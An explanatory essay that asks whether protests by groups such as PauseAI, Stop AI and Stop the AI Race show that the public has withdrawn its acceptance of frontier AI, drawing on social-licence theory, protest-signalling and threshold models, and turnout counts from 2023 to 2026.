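# Protests to pause or stop AI as evidence of lost public acceptance

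## The protest groups, their demands, and the idea of public acceptance

Since 2023, small groups of activists have protested against the companies that build frontier AI. The term covers the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time and the work of building their successors. The activists have marched past the offices of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, gone on hunger strike outside, and blocked doors. Most of them want the companies to stop training more powerful systems, some for a limited time and some for good. Their reasons vary a lot. Marchers in San Francisco in July 2026 talked about human extinction, job cuts and rising rents, according to Financial Express' *'Stop AI Race'* (2026).

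The protests show that some people object to frontier AI, but it is harder to say what they show about everyone else. People tend to confuse that objection with two further claims, that the companies' legitimacy is contested and that the public has withdrawn its acceptance. Both claims need definitions before anyone can test them against evidence, and the most useful vocabulary comes from mining.

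### Social license to operate

A social license to operate is the informal, revocable acceptance of an activity by the people it affects, as distinct from legal permission. The phrase is usually traced to a World Bank meeting in March 1997, where Jim Cooney, an executive at the Canadian gold-mining company Placer Dome, is said to have used it. *Energy Projects, Social Licence, Public Acceptance and Regulatory Systems in Canada* (Colton, Corscadden and colleagues, 2016) describes the trouble the industry was in. In 1996, a tailings dam failed at a Placer Dome mine in the Philippines, and toxic mud buried a village. In an opinion poll that year, mining came last of 24 American industries, behind tobacco.

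Cooney probably popularized the phrase "social licence to operate" but did not invent it. Vanclay (2026), in *Questioning the origin of the expression ‘social licence to operate’*, traced the phrase to a doctoral thesis and a Shell executive's speech, both from 1996, and the idea to a British inquiry of 1993–1995 into the future of business. The inquiry's members criticized old-fashioned companies for assuming they could tell from the law alone whether the public finds a business acceptable.

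A company can hold every permit and still lack public acceptance. In CFJC Today's *How social licence came to dominate the pipeline debate in Canada*, Cooney described two kinds of approval, a government permit and the support of local communities and their allies. He meant this as practical advice, since companies that neglect local support end up in court and can't start digging. "Social license" later came to mean something a company *ought* to have, and opponents of mining began to use the phrase against the industry. Breakey (2023), in *The Social Licence to Operate*, describes activists using it to demand that operations stop and companies using it to advertise how well they get on with their neighbors.

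Consultants to the mining industry tried to make the idea more exact with a pyramid of four levels. At the bottom, the community withholds or withdraws the license. At the levels above, it accepts the project, then approves of it, and finally identifies with it. Legitimacy separates withdrawal from acceptance, while credibility and trust matter higher up. Colton and colleagues point out that this model never went through meaningful peer review, so it deserves only modest weight. It is still helpful for showing that acceptance is a low bar, since a public can dislike frontier AI and distrust the people who run it, yet still tolerate it.

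It is hard to say whose acceptance counts, though for a mine one can at least start with the people who live next to it. Breakey distinguishes communities of place, such as residents worried about their water, from communities of interest, such as an international environmental group, and notes that nobody has settled how widespread acceptance or rejection must be within either. The problem is much harder for frontier AI. Data centers have neighbors, but the harm that many protesters fear would reach people in countries with no AI company. One could count San Francisco residents, American voters, ChatGPT users, or everyone alive, and there is no reason to expect the same answer from each group.

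Vanclay holds that obvious protest clearly reveals the absence of a social license, while the absence of protest does not show that a community has granted one. The second claim seems right for AI too. The first is plausible for a village, where a few dozen protesters may be a good share of the adults. Applied to a technology that affects billions, it would let a few dozen people revoke the license for everyone. Colton and colleagues were more careful in their work on Canadian pipelines and wind farms, treating it as an open question whether growing public attention to energy projects, including protests, went with lower acceptance of them.

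### Contested legitimacy and withdrawn acceptance

Scholars of organizations use finer distinctions. In *Organizational Legitimacy*, Deephouse, Bundy and colleagues (2016) define legitimacy as the perceived appropriateness of an organization to a social system, and sort organizations into four states: accepted, proper, debated and illegitimate. People take an accepted organization for granted, while a proper one has passed a deliberate check. A debated organization faces active disagreement, often between dissidents and the organization itself.

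Contested legitimacy, as used here, is close to their "debated", but the test is somewhat stricter. An identifiable group has to publicly deny that a company has the right to do what it does, and others have to treat the denial as needing an answer. The evidence is therefore a named group, a demand that challenges the company's right to act, and a response, such as a chief executive arguing back or a legislator taking up the demand. An objection doesn't count as a contest until someone with standing responds to it.

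Public acceptance has been withdrawn when most of the affected public no longer tolerates an activity, whether or not the law allows it. Evidence for this has to include people who don't attend protests. Representative surveys would need to show that a majority wants the work stopped, even when the questions mention the drawbacks of stopping it. People's behavior would ideally match, with votes decided by the issue or customers leaving in large numbers. A majority telling pollsters they are worried is not enough, because people tolerate many things that worry them.

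The outcome of a protest is a poor measure of public acceptance. Boutilier, in *How inter-sectoral power relations condition the meaning of the social licence*, argues that the balance of power determines what a social license means. Companies can effectively grant themselves the license despite dissent where business dominates, while activists have a veto where civic groups dominate, which supports their claim to have withdrawn it. Protesters can block the road to a mine, but a march past an office in San Francisco doesn't interrupt a training run in a data center elsewhere. If AI companies continue despite protests, that may reflect their power and show very little about whether the public accepts what they do.

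Proof that an AI system is safe would not guarantee public acceptance. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) treats legitimacy as a matter of social recognition, separate from whether a system behaves well, so even a perfectly benevolent AI could face a legitimacy crisis. The paper attributes part of the problem to private actors who exercise public-facing authority without recognizable authorization. Several of the protest groups object for this reason, saying that nobody asked the public.

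### From an open letter to a national walkout

The demand for a pause predates the protest groups. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, published an open letter calling on AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell signed it, as did Elon Musk. The signatories wanted all the key actors to take part and governments to impose a moratorium if the companies did not pause quickly, but the companies carried on.

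Two months later, Joep Meindertsma, a Dutch software entrepreneur, put his job on hold and founded PauseAI in Utrecht. Its first action was a protest outside Microsoft's lobbying office in Brussels. According to its *About Us*, PauseAI wants to pause frontier AI "until we can prove it's safe and keep it under democratic control". Unlike the six-month pause proposed in the letter, this one has conditions for ending it and no end date. PauseAI now has chapters in many countries. PauseAI US, led by Holly Elmore, is legally separate and has its own leadership and approach, so one group's decisions are not evidence about the other.

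Stop AI, formed in 2024 and based in Oakland, California, wants a permanent ban on artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hypothetical system that could match people across most intellectual work. PauseAI instead asks for a pause, which allows that development might resume one day if certain conditions are met. Stop AI's members have also accepted arrest for blocking the doors of OpenAI's offices, whereas PauseAI keeps its protests within the law.

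PauseAI's leaders have a strategic reason for this. In *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*, Da Rui and Fournes borrow a scheme from the movement strategist Bill Moyer, in which "rebels" force an issue onto the agenda through defiance while "change agents" organize ordinary citizens and win over the majority. They place PauseAI among the change agents and think it would lose credibility if people saw it as a rebel. Its protests are meant to show how many supporters it has and how serious they are. A PauseAI march can therefore serve as a rough count of supporters. A blockade by a handful of people can't, though it may be better evidence of how strongly those few people feel.

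The newer groups have mostly changed whom they ask to act. Stop the AI Race, led by the former AI researcher Michaël Trazzi, again addresses the chief executives, asking each to commit publicly to pausing frontier development if every other major lab in the world credibly does the same. This condition is meant to answer the standard objection that a company that stops alone hands the lead to its rivals. A company that makes the promise need not change anything until the others match it, but if they all make it and can check on one another, they all stop. The main difficulty is making the pause credible, since somebody has to verify that no lab is training in secret. The promise is also easy to make, so an executive's agreement is less informative than a refusal would be. The group's website cites Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who answered "I think so" when an interviewer raised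 a collective pause in January 2026.

Trazzi's group also wants an international agreement that would include China. According to Hindustan Times' *Over 200 protesters march to OpenAI, Google DeepMind offices demanding AI regulation*, the proposal would let people keep using existing AI systems, but companies would stop training larger and more capable ones. Researchers would move to narrower applications and safety work. Someone who uses a chatbot every day could therefore march for the proposal without contradicting themselves.

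The former film story editor Harry Atkinson and the Extinction Rebellion co-founder Frieda Lurken set up Pull the Plug in Britain in late 2025. The group wants legally binding citizens' assemblies to decide how AI develops. Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’* notes that earlier movements have asked for such assemblies without much success. Still, this is the only demand here that addresses whose acceptance counts, because it proposes a body that could give or refuse it.

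Irreplaceable launched in August 2026. Its founders include climate activists and leaders from civil rights organizations and national labor unions, according to KQED's *‘Freeze AI Now’* (2026). It wants a freeze until the public and Congress have set rules. The table also lists Ban RSI, which targets recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and train their successors with little or no human involvement.

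| Group | Founded | Demand | Tactics allowed or used |
|---|---|---|---|
| PauseAI | May 2023, Utrecht | Pause until frontier AI is safe and under democratic control, secured by treaty | Lawful protest, letters to politicians; no alliance with groups it expects to foster violence |
| PauseAI US | After May 2023 | Pause | Runs its own campaigns |
| Stop AI | 2024 | Permanent ban on AGI | Direct action, including blocked doors |
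| Pull the Plug | Late 2025, Britain | Binding citizens' assemblies | Marches, public discussions |
| Stop the AI Race | By March 2026 | Conditional pause | Marches on company offices |
| QuitGPT | By October 2026 | Stop using ChatGPT | Consumer boycott |
| Evitable | By October 2026 | Freeze, as a partner in Irreplaceable's walkout | Walkout |
| Ban RSI | By October 2026 | Ban on recursive self-improvement | Public campaign |
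| Irreplaceable | August 2026 | Freeze until the public and Congress set rules | Walkouts, rallies |

These demands reflect different degrees of opposition to the companies. *Theorizing the Grey Area between Legitimacy and Illegitimacy* (Siraz, 2022) describes conditional legitimacy, in which people judge an organization favorably but attach constraints. Someone who marches for a conditional pause may see OpenAI this way, but someone who blocks its doors to get AGI banned almost certainly doesn't. Counting both as "opponents of AI" overstates how many people reject the companies outright.

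### Rival readings of the protests

PauseAI's leaders believe the protests reflect a much wider private concern about AI. Da Rui and Fournes write that this concern puts no pressure on politicians because nobody has organized it. They report that Saskia Bricmont, a member of the European Parliament, agreed with them at a conference in Brussels and then asked for more public support. Irreplaceable goes further, declaring on the page for its *National Walkout to Freeze AI* that it is time for "the people" to determine the future of AI. PauseAI's account is in some tension with da Rui and Fournes's statement that most of the general population is oblivious to catastrophic AI risk, since people can hardly have withdrawn their acceptance over a danger they haven't noticed. They might have done so over jobs or electricity bills, but that would be a different majority from the one PauseAI wants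 to speak for.

A skeptic could see the protesters as a loud fringe. Breakey, who was not writing about AI, warns that noisy minorities and elites with media and political connections can improperly influence what a community seems to want. Activist organizations also have a motive to overstate their following, because they need funding and visibility. Da Rui and Fournes's essay, for example, is partly an appeal for money. And companies that obey the law can fairly expect the law, rather than protesters, to decide what they may do. Breakey adds that these problems affect new industries most, because people tolerate old ones partly out of habit. On this view, a protest against frontier AI may show little more than that the technology is new.

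Another possible view is that the protests show only that people dispute who should decide about frontier AI. On this view, the members of the public who stayed home have neither endorsed the protesters nor sided with the companies, and the size of a march matters less than whether anyone with power feels obliged to respond. The view would be wrong if surveys and votes showed that a majority really wanted the work stopped, or if the companies and politicians had never needed to respond.

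## What theory says a small protest can reveal about wider opinion

Activists who claim to speak for a silent majority and skeptics who see a loud fringe are both guessing what the people who stayed home think. Social scientists have studied this problem for decades, mostly in the context of riots, revolutions and elections. Their models apply imperfectly to marches outside company offices, but they explain why turnout is a poor measure of opinion and what would make it a better one.

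### Why people who agree stay home

In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the economist Mancur Olson attacked the common assumption that people who share an interest will act together to further it. Someone who wants frontier AI paused would benefit from a pause whether or not she marched for it, and her marching barely changes the odds of one. It also takes an afternoon. If she thinks only of her own interests, she will stay home and hope that others go, which economists call free riding. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* gives the example of pollution. If I pollute less, the difference is too small for anyone to notice, including me, so I may not bother.

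Olson expected rational, self-interested people to do nothing for the common good unless their group was very small, or could coerce its members or find some other special way to make them act. Elinor Ostrom notes that this soon became known as the "zero contribution thesis".

The thesis can't be literally true, since people do march, but a weaker version is very plausible: turnout understates the number of people who agree, and nobody knows by how much. Two hundred marchers might represent two thousand sympathizers or twenty million. A small turnout therefore doesn't show that few people care, but it is not much evidence that many do, because unpopular causes have free riders too. Estimating public support from a headcount would require knowing how many sympathizers stay home for each one who marches, and that ratio surely depends on the cause, the city and the weather.

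The political scientist Susanne Lohmann (1997), in *Why Did the East Germans Rebel?*, argues that many scholars have misread Olson, and that self-interested people will sometimes protest without any help from altruism or wishful thinking. She gives a small example. Ten people live under a regime that falls if at least three of them revolt. Each of them gains 1 if it falls. Revolting costs each person some amount between 0 and 1, all amounts being equally likely, and people know only their own cost. A person's participation matters only if exactly two of the other nine join, so she should join when the probability of that is greater than her cost. Suppose everyone joins if their cost is below some cutoff C. For the cutoff to be consistent with everyone's reasoning, it has to satisfy

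36 C² (1 − C)⁷ = C

where the left side is the probability that exactly two of the nine others have costs below C. The equation has three solutions in the relevant range: 0, about 0.036 and about 0.282. With the first, nobody ever revolts. With the second, each person joins with a probability of 3.6 percent, which implies that the regime falls less than one time in a hundred. With the third, each joins with a probability of 28 percent and the regime falls about 57 percent of the time.

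All ten people want the regime gone in every case, and they face the same risks. Only their expectations about one another differ. Unanimous opposition is therefore compatible with either a successful revolt or no protest at all.

Lohmann was reviewing a book by the sociologist Karl-Dieter Opp and two colleagues, who thought that protesters in Leipzig had overestimated their own influence. Their evidence included a survey of 1,300 residents in late 1990. Lohmann objected that the respondents already knew the revolution had succeeded, that people give up nothing by answering survey questions, and that their answers shift with the wording. Opp replied that the surveys reveal much more about the protesters' attitudes than her formal model, which he found unrealistic and based on too little data. Both criticisms apply to evidence about public opinion on AI. Unlike a count of marchers, a survey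 can reach the people who stayed home, but it can't show what they would give up for their opinion.

### Costly signals and the discount for activists

A costly signal is an act that demands so much of the actor that an insincere person is unlikely to perform it. It works only if the act is harder to justify for someone who doesn't mean it. Spending a sunny afternoon at a march is easy even for the mildly curious, but risking arrest or a career is not, and a hunger strike is about as demanding as lawful protest gets. Like a blockade, a hunger strike is better evidence of how strongly the protester feels than of how many people agree, because someone with extreme convictions might undertake it whatever the rest of the public thinks.

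Lohmann's *A Signaling Model of Informative and Manipulative Political Action* (1993) models mass protest. Each person has some private information about whether the current policy is bad, and protesting takes effort. A political leader can't observe this information directly but can see how many people turn out. The people fall into rough groups. Some extremists have such strong preferences that they protest whatever their information suggests. Apathetic moderates care too little to protest even if their information is alarming. The moderates in between stay home if their information suggests the policy is tolerable and protest if it doesn't.

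Only the last group's behavior depends on what its members know. A rational leader therefore estimates how many extremists would have come anyway, subtracts them from the turnout, and learns from the remainder. The leader can't learn what the extremists and the apathetic know, because they would have behaved the same way had they known something else.

The same crowd can be good or bad news for a movement, depending on how many people observers expected. Suppose a city's officials expect 150 regular activists at any march against AI. If 160 people come, the officials learn almost nothing. If 400 come, the most likely explanation for the extra 250 is that people who don't usually protest have become worried. If only 60 come, the officials should conclude that the cause is weaker than they thought.

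In practice, turnout is hard to compare with expectations because nobody publishes the expected number. Organizers have a reason to lower expectations before a march, and opponents have a reason to raise them. An observer who knows the movement well can estimate turnout reasonably well from its mailing lists and past events, but a newspaper reader usually can't.

In Lohmann's (1995) *A Signaling Model of Competitive Political Pressures*, people can act for the status quo, act against it, or abstain, and the policymaker learns from abstentions as well as actions. An observer of AI protests would have to consider that supporters of frontier AI have very little reason to march, since the companies are already doing what they want. The absence of supportive rallies outside OpenAI is therefore no sign that the company lacks supporters.

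Leipzig is the standard example of protest turnout that conveyed new information. In June 1953, half a million East Germans revolted and the regime violently suppressed them. There were no mass demonstrations for the next 36 years, but that did not mean people accepted the regime. In the autumn of 1989, people in Leipzig marched on thirteen consecutive Mondays. More than 300,000 came on November 6, and the Berlin Wall fell a few days later. Lohmann, in *The Dynamics of Informational Cascades*, studied 42 Monday demonstrations there between 1989 and 1991. She interprets them as an informational cascade, in which each turnout made public some of what people privately knew about the regime and so affected who came next.

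East Germans knew from daily life how their government treated them, so each additional marcher added a little independent evidence. An important weakness in the comparison is that most people who march against frontier AI have no private knowledge of what happens inside the companies, and many have read the same books and articles. Two hundred people who share a source provide far fewer than two hundred independent pieces of evidence about the danger. Someone who has worked at an AI company, or lost a job to its product, has private information, so their presence should count for more.

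Protest can even leave the public worse informed. An election already combines some of what voters separately know, and *Information Aggregation through Costly Political Action* (Lohmann 1994) finds that political action beforehand may add noise to the result. No election has been mainly about frontier AI, so a protest may still supply information that no vote has. But the finding is a reason not to assume that more protest always gives a better reading of what people want.

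### Thresholds and hidden opinion

Whether people join a protest also depends on how many others do. Few people want to be one of six protesters outside an office, but some of the rest would happily join six thousand. In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978), the sociologist Mark Granovetter describes each person by a threshold, the number of others they would have to see taking part before they joined. The threshold reflects everything that affects the decision, including how much they care about the cause, what they risk and whether they like crowds.

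In a hypothetical crowd of 100 people, each person has a different threshold, from 0 to 99, for how many others must be rioting before they join. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window. The person with threshold 1 sees one rioter and joins in. Two rioters are enough for the person with threshold 2, three for the next, and the riot grows until all 100 have joined.

If the person whose threshold is 1 is replaced by someone whose threshold is 2, the first person still breaks the window, but everyone else is waiting to see at least two rioters. The riot ends with one rioter instead of 100. Granovetter imagines how a newspaper would report this second case: "A demented troublemaker broke a window while a group of solid citizens looked on." Yet the average threshold has only gone from 49.5 to 49.51, a difference no survey could detect.

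The general rule is simple. Let r(t) be the share of the crowd that has joined by time t, and let F(x) be the share of people whose thresholds are x or lower. Then

r(t + 1) = F[r(t)]

and the crowd stops growing when F(r) = r. In the second crowd, 1 percent of people will act alone. Nobody has a threshold of exactly 1 percent, so F(1%) is still 1 percent and the process stops immediately. Granovetter concludes that it is hazardous to infer what individuals want from what a crowd does.

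*Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II* (Macy and Evtushenko, 2020) describes a crowd in which everyone would join after seeing one other person do so, but nobody will go first, so nothing happens. People in that crowd are much more willing to join than those in Granovetter's first one, where the average person waits for about 50 others and yet everyone ends up rioting.

Macy and Evtushenko also found that occasional errors can remove this fragility in larger crowds. In Granovetter's model, people follow their thresholds exactly, but real people sometimes join early on a whim or go home for no good reason. Macy and Evtushenko simulated crowds of 100 with an average threshold of 25 and a standard deviation of about 12. When people followed their thresholds exactly, about a quarter of the crowds reached nearly full participation and the rest failed. When people made errors about 3 percent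 of the time on average, those who joined on a whim served as the missing instigators, and participation rose to the whole crowd within 25 rounds. In groups of ten, the outcome remained hard to predict.

The lack of an instigator can explain why a march fails to grow in its first month or never spreads beyond a close circle of friends. It explains less well why a movement stays small for years in a population of millions, where somebody is always trying to start something. Years of low turnout are therefore some evidence that most people have high thresholds, meaning they would join only after many others had. But high thresholds don't show that people are content, since a person who thinks marching is useless may also have one.

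A large, sudden surge of protest doesn't necessarily mean that most people care a lot. In the simulations, random errors sometimes set off a cascade in groups with only a weak interest in acting.

People may also express a public preference that differs from their private one, which the economist Timur Kuran called preference falsification. Macy and Evtushenko list it among the proposed explanations for why the revolution in Iran and the collapse of the Soviet Union were such a surprise. When people hide their dislike of a regime, everyone overestimates its support, including others who dislike it. A modest protest can then matter a great deal, because it shows those others that they aren't alone.

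A resident of San Francisco or London who dislikes frontier AI can tell a pollster, a neighbor or a newspaper without fear of prison, unlike people living under the regimes that looked invincible until they fell. If a majority secretly wanted the work stopped, anonymous surveys should detect it long before mass protests began. That was hardly possible in East Germany. Concealment is more plausible inside the AI companies and among people whose income depends on them, because they could lose their jobs for speaking up. Hidden opinion there would be important, but it wouldn't amount to hidden opposition among the public.

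### Worthiness, unity, numbers and commitment

Observers judge a protest by the people they see in the street, because they cannot see thresholds or private information. In *Social Movements as Historically Specific Clusters of Political Performances*, the sociologist and historian Charles Tilly (1993) defines a social movement as a sustained challenge to powerholders in the name of a population living under their power. The challengers make their case by repeatedly displaying that population's worthiness, unity, numbers and commitment.

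According to Tilly (2004), in *Social Movements, 1768-2004*, protesters can show worthiness through sober behavior, neat clothes, and the presence of clergy or mothers with children. They can show unity with matching banners and singing, numbers with signatures and full streets, and commitment by braving bad weather, resisting repression and making visible sacrifices.

These displays developed as answers to British authorities, who used to dismiss inconvenient demands by saying that the protesters were a handful of malcontents, that most people in the same position disagreed with them, and that they had adequate legal means of redress. Skeptics say much the same about the AI protests today. They may be right, since some protest groups are small and unrepresentative.

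Tilly describes an implicit scorecard on which activists, observers and opponents came to agree:

numbers × commitment × unity × worthiness

The terms in Tilly's formula are multiplied together, so a movement loses its standing when any one of them falls toward zero. It achieves little if nobody respects it, however large the crowd, or if almost nobody joins, however worthy the members. Strength in one term can also offset weakness in another, so a small movement may compensate with great determination. Tilly notes that small factions within fragmented movements tend toward terrorism or conspicuous self-destruction, while movements with many members of uncertain commitment prefer brief, enormous gatherings. A hunger strike by a tiny group is roughly what one would expect from the formula. The formula is an informal description, not a measured law, although researchers have since run experiments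 to test the four displays it combines.

A high score means that powerholders have to take the movement seriously. This is closer to contested legitimacy than to withdrawn acceptance, because a determined minority can score well without majority support. Tilly distinguishes activists from the population they claim to speak for, and the overlap can be very small. Very few enslaved people took part in the British campaigns against slavery, yet the campaigners were right, so an unrepresentative group can have a good cause. But an AI protest group that claims to speak for "the people" has an unusual problem, since that population includes satisfied chatbot users and AI company employees.

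Wouters and Walgrave (2015), in *(De)mobilizing Description?*, propose diversity as a fifth display, meaning that participants come from all walks of life. They argue that diversity, unlike the other four displays, hints that the protesters are representative. Five coders scored 544 Belgian television items about protests on a scale from 5 to 25. Unity averaged 18.9 and commitment 17.9, but numbers averaged 12.4 and diversity 12.5. Unity and commitment also varied less from one protest to another. The researchers suspect that journalists take both for granted, since people who bother to protest presumably agree and care.

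Marchers are united and committed at nearly all protests, whether or not the cause is popular, so these traits are weak evidence of public opinion. A turnout of nurses, truck drivers and retired engineers who had never marched before would be much stronger evidence, for the same reason that the leader in Lohmann's model pays attention to moderates.

### A worked example with invented numbers

Probability theory gives a way to combine these considerations using the likelihood ratio, which measures how much more probable an observation is if one hypothesis is true than if its rival is true. A ratio of 1 means that the observation does not help choose between them. The numbers below are invented, and only the reasoning applies to real protests.

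Suppose an observer starts out thinking there is a 0.30 probability that the public has withdrawn its acceptance of frontier AI. She then learns that a protest drew at least 200 people. She thinks this had a probability of 0.9 if acceptance has been withdrawn and 0.6 if it hasn't, since dedicated activists can often find 200 people in a contented city. The likelihood ratio is 0.9 / 0.6 = 1.5. By Bayes' theorem, her new probability is

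(0.9 × 0.30) / (0.9 × 0.30 + 0.6 × 0.70) = 0.27 / 0.69 ≈ 0.39

Suppose instead that she learns only that turnout stayed under 1,000. She gives this a probability of 0.7 under withdrawal and 0.95 otherwise, because a public that had really turned against the technology would be more likely to produce a large crowd. Her new probability is

(0.7 × 0.30) / (0.7 × 0.30 + 0.95 × 0.70) = 0.21 / 0.875 = 0.24

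The existence of a protest raises an observer's estimate of public opposition to AI, while its small size lowers that estimate. Activists tend to report that the protest happened and skeptics that it was small, so each can be reasoning correctly from half of the evidence.

An honest observer would use both facts. The assumptions above already determine the probability of any range of turnout. For example, if at least 200 people come with probability 0.9 and fewer than 1,000 come with probability 0.7, the probability that at least 200 but fewer than 1,000 come is 0.9 + 0.7 − 1 = 0.6.

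| Turnout | Probability if acceptance is withdrawn | Probability otherwise | Observer's new estimate, starting from 0.30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 200 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| 200 to 999 | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.32 |
| 1,000 or more | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.72 |

A protest of a few hundred people raises her estimate only slightly, from 0.30 to 0.32. A crowd in the thousands would change it much more, and so would a well-advertised march that almost nobody attended.

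The result depends heavily on how easily activists could draw a crowd in a contented city. If a committed network can nearly always gather 200 people, the 0.6 should perhaps be 0.85, and learning that at least 200 came then raises the estimate only to 0.31. This is another form of Lohmann's discount. The more of the turnout an observer could have predicted without knowing public opinion, the closer the likelihood ratio is to 1.

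An observer can also be misled by counting repeated protests as independent evidence. Suppose the same 200 people march ten times, and she treats each march as new evidence with a likelihood ratio of 1.5. Her estimate rises from 0.30 to 0.96, although she has only learned about the same 200 people. Later marches are informative mainly if new people come or the old ones stop coming.

The example's "otherwise" also groups a public that is happy with the AI companies with one that is uneasy but tolerates them. A march might be much more likely if the public is uneasy than if it is happy, so an observer who sees one could infer that some discontent exists. But the march would barely help her decide whether most people want the work stopped.

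### Refusing consent to a lethal risk

Some protesters could fairly reply that inferring public opinion from their protest misses its point. They are refusing to let a company put their lives at risk, and on this view the refusal counts however few people join in.

A surgeon who wants to perform a dangerous operation needs the patient's consent, and can't obtain it by polling the other patients on the ward. Ninety-nine people who accept a risk to their own lives have no authority to accept it for the hundredth. If some protesters are right that frontier AI could cause human extinction, the case for requiring consent is stronger than in medicine, because nobody can opt out of extinction the way they can decline a new drug, and no payment could compensate the dead. The companies also chose to create the risk and expect to profit from it. Under those conditions, one person who refuses seems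 to have a serious complaint, and the fact that most people don't mind the risk doesn't answer it.

Under this argument, public acceptance is the wrong test, and the argument doesn't depend on a theory of turnout. It would hold even if every survey showed that the public was content, so it can't be evidence that the public has withdrawn its acceptance.

The obvious objection is that this argument gives every individual a veto. Driving a car or flying an airliner puts people on the ground at a small risk of death, and few of them ever agreed to it. If one refusal were enough to forbid a lethal risk, everyday activities like these would have to stop. A pause might be forbidden too. If more advanced AI would speed up the search for a cure, a dying patient could refuse to consent to the delay. Defenders of the argument can answer that imposing a danger is worse than failing to remove one, and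 that the protesters didn't cause the patient's illness. This is a reasonable answer to the patient, but it doesn't address cars and airliners, whose operators do impose a danger.

Limiting the veto to large risks would forbid a one-in-ten chance of killing someone but allow a one-in-a-billion chance. That seems sensible and matches how people treat most other dangers. But the companies and the protesters disagree about how large the risk is, so somebody would have to decide whose estimate to use to determine whether the veto applied.

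A more modest version of the argument drops the veto and holds that each person exposed to a lethal risk may demand a justification and a fair say in the decision. A company that ignores the demand wrongs them even if no one else makes it. This version is much easier to defend, and it permits driving, since legislatures set the rules of the road and drivers can be held accountable. It also fits groups that ask for citizens' assemblies or new laws better than groups that want an immediate halt. But legislatures and assemblies settle disagreements by voting, so the number of objectors matters again, and a person who refused the risk may be outvoted.

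## How many people have protested, 2023 to 2026

PauseAI's first protest, in Brussels in May 2023, drew about five people. The biggest protests of 2026 drew a few hundred, and one in London may have drawn a thousand. The table lists the main protests and gives both figures where two counts conflict.

| Date | Place | Organizer | Turnout | Who counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | Brussels | PauseAI | About 5 | Unclear |
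| May 2024 | 13 countries | PauseAI | No known total | – |
| 28 February 2026 | London | PauseAI UK, Pull the Plug and others | More than 300, or about 500 | PauseAI; Pull the Plug |
| 21 March 2026 | San Francisco | Stop the AI Race | Nearly 200, or "dozens" | News outlets |
| 11 July 2026 | San Francisco | Stop the AI Race | More than 200 | News outlets |
| Mid-September 2026 | London | Probably PauseAI | Unknown | – |
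| 17 September 2026 | San Francisco | Stop the AI Race | Dozens | News outlet |
| 20 October 2026 | 50 US cities and campuses | Irreplaceable | About two dozen at OpenAI; no known national total | Local news outlet |
| 19 November 2026 | San Francisco | Ban RSI, Stop AI | About three dozen, or more than 100 | News outlets |
| 19 November 2026 | New York | Socialist, climate and other groups | About 30 | News outlet |
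| 21 or 22 November 2026 | London | PauseAI UK | "Hundreds", or about 1,000 | News agencies |

The number of places where a protest is held is a poor guide to how many people took part. A protest in 13 countries on one day can still be small. If every group were the size of the one in Brussels, which had five people, the total would be 65.

### Why the counts differ

PauseAI (2026) counted more than 300 people at the London march in February and called it the largest protest ever to focus specifically on AI. Pull the Plug, which co-organized the march, estimated 500. The estimates may differ because PauseAI UK's turnout figures are roughly the most people present at one time, which is fewer than the total who came, since people arrive late and leave early. Pull the Plug may also simply have guessed more generously. PauseAI UK's organizers say their figure is very uncertain because the crowd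 was too large to see all at once.

About half of the marchers came with PauseAI and the other half with Pull the Plug, which campaigns mainly against harms that AI already causes. Some people supported both groups. So the number who came mainly for a pause may be closer to 150 than to 300. PauseAI's claim to a record also depends on the word "specifically", because Hollywood's writers and actors went on strike in 2023 with limits on AI among their demands, and their two unions together had more than 170,000 members.

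News outlets disagreed about the size of the San Francisco protest on 21 March outside the offices of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. Futurism reported nearly 200 people, but Republic World's *Stop the AI Race* (2026) reported only "dozens". For the July march in the city, *Hundreds protest OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google in San Francisco* (Hunter, 2026) reported hundreds of people, and Hindustan Times reported over 200. If the higher figure for March is right, turnout hardly grew between March and July.

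Turnout in San Francisco then fell. On 17 September only dozens of people marched from OpenAI's headquarters past Anthropic's offices to City Hall, according to Africanews' *Protesters target OpenAI and Anthropic in San Francisco over AI safety fears*. The timing had seemed likely to draw more people, because the heads of both companies were speaking at Dreamforce, a technology conference that brought about 43,000 people to the city, and OpenAI had just disclosed six cases of worrying behavior by its models.

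One likely reason for the drop is that 17 September was a Thursday, while the marches in March and July were on Saturdays. The London marches in February and November were also on a weekend. Of the weekday protests with a known count, only the one in San Francisco on 19 November may have passed 100 people. The difference between a Saturday crowd and a Thursday crowd mostly reflects people's work schedules, though turning out on a weekday is a slightly stronger sign of commitment.

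The walkout was deliberately held on a Tuesday, 20 October. KQED counted about two dozen people outside OpenAI's office in San Francisco, while others rallied in cities and on campuses across the country. If each of the 50 places had drawn the same number, the national total would have been about 1,200, but that is only a guess. A large campus, where the students are already on site, could easily have drawn several times as many people as an office in the Bayview district, and a small town could have drawn only three people. The walkout does show that Irreplaceable could find a willing organizer in each of 50 places within about two months of its launch, probably with help from its founders' union and climate networks.

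### Two protests on 19 November

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026 in the largest stock market debut on record, which raised about $81 billion. Protesters gathered outside the company's headquarters in San Francisco and outside the Nasdaq building in Times Square, New York. Several outlets covered the same few hours, so their reports show how much a turnout figure depends on who counts and when.

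About three dozen people from two groups had gathered in San Francisco by 11:00, according to UA.News' *Protests against Anthropic held in the US after record IPO*, which relays reporting by The Guardian. KQED's *Four Arrests in San Francisco Protest Outside Anthropic Headquarters After IPO* (2026) puts the number who rallied there at more than 100, roughly three times as many.

Both figures may be correct. Katsuyama (2026), in *Anthropic's Wall Street debut met with protests in San Francisco*, describes two consecutive rallies, with a blockade by Stop AI that began at noon. A count at 11:00 would have missed everyone who came for the blockade. The higher figure could be the largest crowd at any one time or the total for both rallies, which might count anyone who stayed for both twice.

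UA.News reported a crowd of about 30 in New York. Six organizations had called the protest, including a branch of the Democratic Socialists of America and several climate groups, according to MetroToday's Italian report *Anthropic debutta in Borsa, fuori dal Nasdaq scatta la protesta* (2026). That is about five people per organization, so a long list of organizations can make a protest look much bigger than it was.

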